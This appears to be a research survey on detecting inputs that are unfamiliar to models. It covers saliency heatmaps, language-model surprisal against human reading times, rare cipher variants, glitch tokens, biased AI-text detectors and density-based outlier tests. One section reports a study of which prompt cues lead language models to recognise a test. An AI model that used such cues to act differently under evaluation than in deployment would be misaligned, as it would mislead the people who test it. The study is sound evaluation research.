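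Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the more accurate ones tended to match people less. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly but scored only 22% on the comparison. This measure uses gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes. Burgert and colleagues instead removed a cue and counted the errors, which may be why their result seems to conflict with this one: they found that modern training brought a network closer to people in which cues it needed.

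Fel and colleagues also trained networks with an extra penalty for differing from the human maps. A vision transformer's score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. The higher score is unsurprising because the penalty targeted it directly, so better evidence comes from a separate test in which 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. With more of the picture visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way, although nobody had trained it to do so.

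### Attribution in a game-playing agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) applied attribution to an agent that played CoinRun. They traced the agent's estimate of success back to a middle layer of the network and grouped the activations there into features. Many of the features matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

Feature attribution explained some odd changes in the agent's estimate of success. Once, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background, resembled a buzzsaw. A person would have seen nothing unusual in either scene.

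The researchers checked the buzzsaw feature by editing the network so that it no longer responded to that feature. Buzzsaws then caused failure in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, buzzsaws caused failure in 32.20% of levels. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the heatmaps had not revealed.

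Hilton and colleagues also noticed that they could interpret the features only when the agent had trained on many different levels. They proposed a "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance, and the interpretable features did indeed represent objects. To test the hypothesis, two researchers rated the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels. The table shows averages over two agents per column, and over both raters for the first row.

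| Number of training levels | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features rated interpretable | 20% | 14% | 68% | 84% |
| New levels completed | 63% | 74% | 97% | 99% |

The ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, attribution will be hardest to read for narrowly trained models, which are also the most likely to have memorised irrelevant cues. The agents trained on 100 levels, for example, seemed to judge their progress from background objects.

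Even a clear coin feature would not show what goal an agent is pursuing. The agent could use the coin to estimate its chance of success and still run past it when somebody moves it, as the agents in the earlier experiment did.

### Which parts of a prompt suggest a test?

Attribution also works on text, where each token (a word or part of a word) gets a score. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) used integrated gradients to find which parts of a prompt lead a language model to treat it as a test.

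Singh and Chaudhary had a separate model write 300 prompts, some in the style of real use and some in the style of a test. In one pair, a developer of a travel diary asks which city to record for a user who has just landed in Kyoto, while the test version asks for the city name in a sentence about "Exampleville". Other test versions were multiple-choice questions. Two Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium, had to label each prompt "Evaluation" or "Deployment". Singh and Chaudhary then attributed the difference between the two labels' scores to the prompt's tokens, using an all-zeros baseline.

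For Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal, and many of them were formatting, such as the brackets around multiple-choice options. For Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% accounted for only about 45%. Singh and Chaudhary take this as a sign that the larger model uses the whole context.

They also asked six models to explain their labels step by step, and had a seventh model sort the explanations. The table lists the models from smallest to largest. "Format" includes artificial-looking names and data, and "context" means reasoning about the prompt's purpose or recognising a known benchmark.

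| Model | Format | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60% | 37% |

The shift is clear but partial, since format still accounts for most of the explanations from the largest models. The evidence for it also comes mainly from what the models wrote, which may not match how they reached their answers. The attribution results cover only two models, and the prompts differed mainly in format and artificial detail, so they could not reveal many other cues. We would expect attribution to be spread more evenly in a model that uses context, but a model that combined many small formatting cues could produce the same pattern.

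All six models are far smaller than the leading ones. Human readers would barely notice a bracket or a placeholder name, but either can provide much of the signal that a prompt is a test.

### How heatmaps mislead

A heatmap can look convincing even when it shows nothing about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. The first is to replace the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer. The second is to train a network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them. A heatmap that reflects what the original network learned should change in both tests.

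Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Their heatmaps barely changed after the researchers randomised the network, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning.

People could still make out the outline of a bird in an integrated gradients heatmap after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the network's layers. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so the picture shows through whatever the gradients are. The signs of the attributions did change, however, and with signs included, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost immediately. The attributions therefore depend on what the network has learned, but a person glancing at the heatmap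 could miss the difference.

The horse classifier passes a stricter test than any of these because its answer changed when Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag. They also had pictures containing the tag to examine. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when people don't know which shortcut to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures in one category. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding the cue to other pictures changed the answer to that category more than 85% of the time.

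Attribution could reveal the cue when the researchers knew what it was and it was easy to see, although blur was harder to detect. When they looked only at pictures without the cue, the heatmaps gave no reliable sign of a problem. This is realistic, because a tester who has never thought of hospital tags has no reason to collect pictures with them. The methods also gave false alarms, highlighting a cue that the network did not use.

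In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, decided whether to recommend a dog classifier. None of the three kinds of explanation helped them detect the faulty models unless they were warned about possible shortcuts. Even then, only one kind helped, and only for visible cues. It tests a model's response to a concept that the user names in advance, and is not a form of feature attribution.

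*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on how well they do this. A method could score well and still be of little use to a person if its heatmaps differ in ways that people don't notice or can't interpret.

A user also cannot always work out from an input's attribution which way the output will move if that input changes. For example, the models *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² both give 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so by completeness their only input, *x*, gets an attribution of 1 in both. But if *x* rises to 1.1, the first output rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.88.

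Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). It covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of its attributions for each model. For models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model will respond when the input changes. A user who wants to know what happens when a cue disappears should therefore remove the cue and run the model again, although the theorem does not imply that these methods fail on every real model.

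Removing a cue can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output may change simply because the network has never seen a picture with a hole in it. Swapping one natural-looking detail for another, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on X-rays, reduces this problem.

### Using a cue and finding an input new

Even a perfectly faithful attribution would not show whether an input is new to the model. Suppose a model computes *x₁* × *x₂* and was trained only on numbers between 1 and 10. The input (0.01, 600) is far outside that range, but its output is 6, and with a baseline of (0, 0) each number gets an attribution of 3. The routine input (2, 3) has the same output and attributions.

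The same can happen with photographs. If a network recognises camels by the sand, the heatmap for a cow on a beach will highlight the sand, just as it would for a camel in a desert. A tester who already suspects the beach picture can learn from the heatmap why the network misclassifies it. But the heatmap doesn't mark the picture as unusual, so a tester with a million unlabelled photographs would not know to look at this one.

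Comparing heatmaps across a dataset might help. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heatmaps to find the different strategies a classifier used. If a picture's heatmap fitted none of the groups, the model might have processed that picture unusually, but this would not show that the model represented it as unfamiliar. The heatmap for the cow on the beach might also still fall into the same group as those for the camels.

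Attribution can reveal more about novelty when there is a novelty score to explain. The factory detector's score was the distance from photographs of faultless products, and the heatmaps showed that part of this score came from fine background detail. For a model that only names objects or writes text, someone first has to find a number that rises when an input is new to the model.

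## When is ordinary text surprising to a language model?

Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The lower the probability of the token that actually appears, the more surprising the text is to the model at that point. People also read one word after another, so researchers can compare the model's predictions with human expectations word by word.

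### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text. Suppose a sentence begins with "I", each word is one token, and a model gives these probabilities to the next three:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (−ln *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| purchased | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.69 |
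| banana | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The average surprisal is 2.30, so the perplexity is e to the power 2.30, or 10. On average, the model is as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If the last word is "cassowary" instead, with a probability of 0.0001, its surprisal is 9.21 and the perplexity rises to 100. In a text of a thousand tokens, the same substitution would raise the perplexity by less than 1%, so the perplexity of a long text can fail to reveal a single bizarre word.

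A word can have high surprisal without being odd. "Purchased" has a higher surprisal than "banana" here only because so many verbs can follow "I". This also makes it harder to use perplexity to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Comparing surprisal with reading times

According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, words with higher surprisal take more effort to read. Researchers test this by timing readers, either with an eye tracker that records how long the eyes rest on each word or with self-paced reading, in which a person presses a key to reveal the next word. Like naming errors, reading times measure how hard a word is to read, not how odd it seems.

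Long words take longer to read in any context. Researchers therefore fit a baseline formula that predicts reading times from properties such as a word's length and position, then add surprisal and see how much the predictions improve:

ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted formula gives the observed times, so a larger ΔLL means that surprisal explains those times better.

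In early studies, models that were better at predicting the next word also explained reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse with 17 models from three families, with up to 66 billion parameters. In every family, the smallest model explained reading times best. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

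The larger models were too good at predicting names, other nouns and adjectives. "Presley" is easy for a model to predict after "Elvis", but people still take time to read names. For the kinds of word that contributed most to the pattern, average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest models than in the smallest. Each bit is a factor of two in probability, so the largest models gave these words at least four times the probability. The most common mismatch in ordinary prose is text that a large model predicts easily but people take effort to read.

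### Why larger models fit reading times worse

During training, a model's expectations become more human-like at first, then less so. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, estimates that the similarity peaks at about two billion training tokens for most models. Pythia, a family of open models often used in such studies, was trained on 300 billion.

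Rare words account for much of the later decline. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, sorted words into five groups by frequency and found the effect of size strongest in the rarest group. Pythia models of all sizes gave similar surprisals until about four billion tokens into training, when the larger ones began to predict rare words better. Hiding all but the last few dozen tokens of context raised the larger models' surprisal more than the smaller models', which suggests that the larger models had been using clues from further back.

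Exposure to the test passages in training does not seem to explain why larger models fit reading times worse. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) trained three models on 20.9 billion tokens that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any of the passages. The larger models still fit reading times worse in all five collections. Deliberately training the models on the passages made the pattern stronger. The largest of these models had only 162 million parameters, but the researchers also searched the training data of bigger models and found few of the passages there in full.

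Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the gap to differences in long-term and short-term memory. Long-term memory differs because models see far more text. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Short-term memory differs because a model keeps an exact record of everything in its context. When a passage appears twice, models give the repeated words a probability close to 1, but people's reading does not speed up nearly as much as it would if they remembered the passage verbatim.

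Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose instead that readers' eyes respond mostly to simple statistics. Readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to plan that eye movement before it can have fully worked out how the previous words fit together. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and a bigram model predicts each word only from the one before it. Michaelov and Levy followed Pythia models through training and found that their surprisal matched reading times best when it most resembled bigram surprisal. For the time readers first spend on a word, the correlation between the match to reading times and the resemblance to bigram surprisal was 0.993. However, both change during training, so something else that changes with training could be driving them.

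The effect of model size is also less general than the English studies suggested. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models with between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on three collections. For total reading time, ΔLL rose from 1,216 with the smallest model to 2,642 with the largest on a detective novel, but fell from 100 to 28 on encyclopaedia-style passages. On news reports it peaked with the middle-sized model. Resemblance to n-grams could explain the decline on the passages and the news reports, but it did not fit the results on the novel.

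### Predictions from a model's inner layers

All these comparisons used the model's final output. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the activations at any layer into a provisional prediction. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, did this for 21 models. On self-paced reading of the ten stories, the average ΔLL was more than three times as high for the first fifth of the layers as for the last fifth. When they used each model's best layer, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones.

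Picking the best layer after seeing the results favours models with more layers, but the finding does not depend on a single layer. In most comparisons with models of a billion parameters or more, a majority of the inner layers beat the best final layer in the same family. Early layers also resembled a bigram model more closely than late ones, which fits Michaelov and Levy's proposal. A large model may therefore compute something close to human expectations in its inner layers and then improve on them before the final output.

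The course of a prediction through the layers might also matter. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, define a word's resolution depth as the average position of the changes in its surprisal, weighted by their size:

*D* = Σ *vᵢ* |*sᵢ* − *sᵢ₋₁*| ÷ Σ |*sᵢ* − *sᵢ₋₁*|

Here *sᵢ* is the surprisal after layer *i*, and *vᵢ* is the midpoint of that layer on a scale from 0 (input) to 1 (output). In a model with four layers, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If a word's surprisal goes 10, 4, 3, 3, 2, then *D* is 0.25. If it goes 10, 9, 9, 8, 2, then *D* is 0.75. Both words end with a surprisal of 2, although the model processed them differently.

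Across eight English collections and ten models, people read words with a high *D* more slowly than equally surprising words with a low *D*. Adding *D* improved predictions of reading time about a third as much as adding entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was before the word appeared. The improvement from *D* varied widely between collections, and its estimated average for collections of this kind was too small to distinguish from zero.

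### Human surprise is more than one quantity

Surprisal does not explain every difficulty in reading. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", where readers tend to think at first that the hiker came across a dog. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal values from different language models. Surprisal largely explained the extra time readers took when they carried on to the next word, but none of the 409 sets explained how often readers looked back or how long they spent rereading.

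The N400 is an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, report that after the first two billion training tokens, larger models and longer training improved the fit to the N400 but worsened the fit to reading times. They suggest that reading times reflect surface statistics, while the N400 reflects meaning.

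Researchers can choose from so many layers, models and human measures that they can easily find a good match. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) proves that for any pattern of reading difficulty, someone could construct a language model whose surprisal reproduces it. A match is therefore informative only if researchers had an independent reason to choose that model. Similarly, in the duckling example, a suitable choice of weights could make any bird the odd one out.

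### Common and rare versions of the same task

An entire task can also be unfamiliar to a model, even when each word of the request is ordinary. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How" into "Ipx". Anyone who understands the method can undo a shift of 2 as easily as a shift of 3. But some shifts are far more common on the web than others. Forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and tutorials often use 1. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that shift ciphers therefore make it possible to separate how hard a task is from how often it appears in training data.

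In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on a hundred sentences from news articles, each encoded with all 25 possible shifts of the alphabet. The prompt named the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with every other shift. For "Well, if they don't come, so be it" encoded with a shift of 2, its output was "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." A shift of 13 is about 60 times more common than a shift of 2 in web text. Difficulty with counting can't explain the lower score for a shift of 2, because a shift of 13 requires more counting.

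Other pairs of tasks showed the same pattern:

| Common version | GPT-4 accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a shift of 3 | 76% | Undo a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | The same with the ending "-uv" | 13% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Calculate (9/5)*x* + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | Calculate (7/5)*x* + 31 | 0% |
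| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

Sorting numbers is a useful check because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. The comparison with people is less convincing for alphabetical order, because people have also practiced it far more than its reverse and might be slower at the rare version too.

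The answer matters as well as the task. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence to 13% when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Although a cipher has only one correct answer, P(output), the general probability of the answer as a piece of text, matters if the model is even slightly unsure of the decoding. Suppose the correct answer fits the cipher with a probability of 0.9 but is gibberish, with a general probability of one in a billion. A wrong answer fits with a probability of only 0.001 but is a real word, with a general probability of one in 100,000. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ for the correct answer and 10⁻⁸ for the wrong one, so the wrong answer is about 11 times as likely.

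An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) looks like this kind of error. GPT-4o had to shift each letter of "udnler coptzh" back three places, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". It described the method correctly and got the second word right, but wrote "ranker" instead of "rakibo".

### How much of the gap remains?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have closed most of the gap on the simple versions of these tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments with a preview of OpenAI's o1, which formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%.

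The difference between common and rare versions of a task came back when the tasks were harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 was substantially better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It handled cipher shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence, but did worse with 12 when the text was improbable. Its overall accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable texts to 47% for the least. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 used far more reasoning tokens for the rare cipher and the rare kind of acronym, a difference not visible in the answers alone.

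Later work supports this. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method of writing better instructions for a model, which helped most with the uncommon shifts. The method also improved the results of two weaker reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at its low setting, so these models must still have been making avoidable mistakes.

The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these, and they can run code, which makes a shift cipher trivial. Differences in accuracy on such simple tasks have probably shrunk further. If familiarity still matters, it is more likely to show in how much reasoning a model needs or in long tasks where small errors accumulate.

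### Glitch tokens

For a few strings, the mismatch comes from how developers build a model. Before training, a program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually choose that vocabulary by counting frequent strings in a collection of text that may differ from the training text. A string can therefore be in the vocabulary but hardly ever appear in training.

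The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described in February 2023. People would take it for a screen name and could easily copy it. Some models have the whole string as a single token in their vocabulary, but it was so rare in their training data that training barely adjusted how they represent it. The token can trigger unintended behaviour in these models.

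Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a method for finding such tokens automatically and found them in many different models. It combines three sources of evidence:

1. An analysis of the tokenizer, which can reveal entries that ordinary text would rarely or never produce.
2. Indicators from the model's own numbers. Each token has a list of numbers that training adjusts, and those of a neglected token bear little sign of adjustment.
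3. Prompts that test how the model handles the suspected token, for example by asking for a copy of it.

Unlike most tests of novelty, the second step needs neither the training data nor a set of typical inputs. But it does require access to the model's internal values, which many companies keep private. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) works without this access and looks for anomalous tokens through single-token predictions in which the model has low confidence.

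### When predictable text looks machine-written

Text can also be predictable to a model for reasons that do not apply to people. Oh and Linzen give the Declaration of Independence as an extreme case. Models have probably memorised it, which sometimes takes only a handful of exposures, while most people could not recite more than a line or two.

Memorised text can cause errors in programs that try to detect machine-written text. Language models tend to choose tokens to which they assign high probability, so their text usually has low perplexity, and many detectors use low perplexity as evidence of a machine author. A detector that relied on perplexity alone would probably flag the Declaration of Independence, because memorised and generated text are both easy to predict.

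Detectors also often mistake essays by non-native English writers for machine text, even though these essays are not famous. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on essays by people. The detectors were nearly perfect on 88 essays by American eighth-grade pupils. On 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, they wrongly labelled 61% as machine-written on average. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), adds that 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

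Besides the writers' first language, the two sets of essays differed in other ways, such as their topics and the writers' ages, so rewriting the same essays gives better evidence. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them. When they asked it to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more. Asking ChatGPT to polish its own college admission essays with literary language likewise cut detection rates from as much as 100% to at most 13%. These detectors date from 2023 and newer ones may use other signals, but the experiments show that a text's predictability to a model can be a poor test of who wrote it.

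### New word sequences and creative ones

Counts of word sequences can also stand in for novelty. An expression has high n-gram novelty if its sequences of *n* words are rare or absent in a large reference collection. Researchers have begun to use this measure to score how creative a text is.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared n-gram novelty with the judgment of expert writers. The experts closely read passages by people and by AI models and made 8,618 annotations of whether expressions were novel, made sense and suited their context. They were more likely to judge an expression creative if it had higher n-gram novelty, but they judged only about 9% of the expressions in the top quarter by n-gram novelty to be creative.

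Most new sequences of words are unremarkable. A sentence that lists a street address and a delivery time may never have appeared before, but no reader would notice. Other sequences are new because they are wrong. In text by open-source language models, expressions with higher n-gram novelty tended to fit their context less well, which was not the case in text by people. Counting sequences does not distinguish a fresh metaphor from a mistake. When Saakyan and colleagues had another language model rate novelty, its ratings matched expert writers' preferences on a separate dataset more closely than an n-gram measure did.

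## Can a statistical score tell what is new to a model?

Researchers have built scores similar to perplexity for images and activations to try to find unfamiliar inputs without relying on people to judge what looks odd. Each score compares an input with reference data, and the choice of what to compare often matters more than the precision of the comparison.

### House numbers that score as more familiar than the training photographs

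Generative image models learn which pictures are probable. They usually treat pixel values as continuous, so they give each picture a probability density, which is probability per unit of volume. Christopher Bishop proposed the obvious test for novelty in 1994, which is to flag any input with a low density.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this test can fail completely. They trained Glow, a model that can calculate a picture's exact density, on one collection of pictures and then used it to score pictures of a very different kind. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is a picture's total surprisal in bits divided by the number of values in the picture. A lower figure means a higher density.

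| Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each), so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. By this measure, the house numbers were far less unusual than photographs of the kind the model was trained on. Two other types of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow did not help. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give pictures of animals and vehicles a higher density than house numbers. Pictures of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per value.

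Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect to how much pixel values vary. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around it, so they lie in the middle of the region that the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned that a single value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For data with the same mean and a variance of *v*, the average log density is −0.919 − *v*/2. That is −1.419 for the training data, where *v* is 1, and −1.044 for data with a variance of 0.25. So the model gives the second set a higher average log density, although it wasn't trained on that set. Over 3,072 independent values, the difference is 1,152 nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

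The mathematical argument is approximate and covers a simplified version of Glow. It predicts that fading a photograph towards grey will raise its density, because fading reduces its variance. Nalisnick and colleagues found this effect for both CIFAR-10 photographs and images of house numbers.

### Why the most probable point almost never occurs

In a space with many dimensions, the densest point can be one that practically never comes up. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But more than 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads and only one has 100, so exactly 60 heads comes up about 8% of the time, while 100 heads essentially never does.

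The same thing happens with 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (a standard Gaussian distribution). The log density of a sample **x** is:

log *p*(**x**) = constant − ½(*x₁*² + *x₂*² + … + *x₃₀₇₂*²)

The densest point has every value at 0. In a real sample, the square of each value averages 1, so the squares add up to about 3,072 and the log density is about 1,536 nats below the maximum. The sum has a standard deviation of 78, so nearly all samples fall between about 2,840 and 3,310, far from 0. If the values were pixels, the densest picture would be plain grey and every real sample would look like static. A detector that flags only low densities would rate the grey picture as the most normal.

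Statisticians call the region where nearly all samples fall the typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) used this idea to propose flagging inputs whose log density is too far from the average in either direction. They report that this detected several of the datasets that the original test had missed.

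Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) compared this two-sided test with others in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, using both a deep generative model trained on CIFAR-10 and a plain Gaussian fitted to the same pictures. The table gives AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance level and a lower value means the test usually ranks the new pictures as more familiar than the old ones.

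| What the test flags | Deep model, celebrity faces | Deep model, house numbers | Plain Gaussian, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low density | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Density far from the average on either side | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Leftover patterns in the prediction errors | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The plain Gaussian has the same fault as the deep model, so the fault is not limited to neural networks. The two-sided test does much better on house numbers but worse on faces, for which low density was already a good sign of novelty. It also checks only a single number, the density. If two values repeat throughout a sequence and their squares average 1, the sequence has exactly the typical density, but no random sample would look like that. Wang and colleagues' test, in the last row, catches this case by predicting each value from the earlier ones and looking for regularities in the errors.

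With a plain Gaussian, it can tell most of these benchmark collections apart using a linear formula that does not represent objects such as dogs or digits. A high AUROC on them is therefore little evidence that a detector responds to what the pictures show.

### Density depends on how somebody records the data

A better model would not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even the true density cannot settle which inputs are unusual, because it changes when somebody records the same data in another way. If *f* is a reversible transformation of a single value *x*, then:

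density of *f*(*x*) = density of *x* ÷ |slope of *f* at *x*|

The density falls where *f* stretches the scale and spreads the points out, and rises where *f* compresses it. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1 with density 2*x*. Someone could record *x*, its square or its fourth power, and recover *x* exactly from any of them.

| Recorded value | Density at *x* = 0.1 | Density at *x* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
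| *x* | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| *x*² | 1 | 1 |
| *x*⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

The point 0.1 is the more unusual one in the first row and the more ordinary one in the last. The middle row passes *x* through its cumulative distribution, which is the probability of drawing a value no greater than *x* and here equals *x*². The slope of a cumulative distribution at any point is the density there, so passing a variable through its own cumulative distribution divides the density by itself and makes every point equally dense. Le Lan and Dinh extend this to any number of dimensions. The typicality test fails too, because after this transformation every point has exactly the average log density and passes.

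Pixel values are arguably a sensible way to record a picture and fourth powers are not, and Le Lan and Dinh do not deny that some representations are more useful than others. They object that researchers rely on a particular representation without saying so, when that choice strongly affects which pictures count as unusual. The weights in the ugly duckling theorem had the same role.

The argument applies only to continuous values. Relabelling a language model's tokens does not change their probabilities, so the argument does not apply to perplexity. Perplexity still has the problem of the coin, however, because a page that repeats one word can have a very low perplexity and be unlike anything in the training text.

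### Repairs and what they assume

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five types of fix and criticises them all for relying on one or a few summary numbers. Each also needs an assumption about how new inputs differ from familiar ones.

| Repair | What it flags | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | Density far from the training average | New inputs differ in density |
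| Likelihood ratio | Low density compared with a second, "background" model | The background model captures what is irrelevant |
| Input complexity | Low density for a picture that compresses so easily | New inputs with a high density are simple pictures |
| Watanabe-Akaike criterion | Disagreement among separately trained models | Models agree mainly about familiar inputs |
| Likelihood regret | Density that would rise sharply if the model adapted to this input | The model already fits familiar inputs about as well as it can |

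The complexity correction measures how many bits a generative model saves compared with an ordinary image compressor. Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits per value for a photograph of a dog and the compressor needs 5.0, while for a house number they need 2.4 and 3.2. The model saves 1.5 bits on the dog but only 0.8 on the house number, so the house number now counts as less familiar. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a correction of this kind raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.16 to 0.86. But the AUROC was only 0.39 when the training pictures came from TinyImageNet and the new ones from CIFAR-10, perhaps because neither collection is much simpler than the other.

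A ratio of densities also doesn't depend on how the data are recorded, because changing the recording scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a detector needs the ratio of an input's density among new inputs to its density among familiar ones. Nobody can calculate that ratio without knowing what the new inputs will be like.

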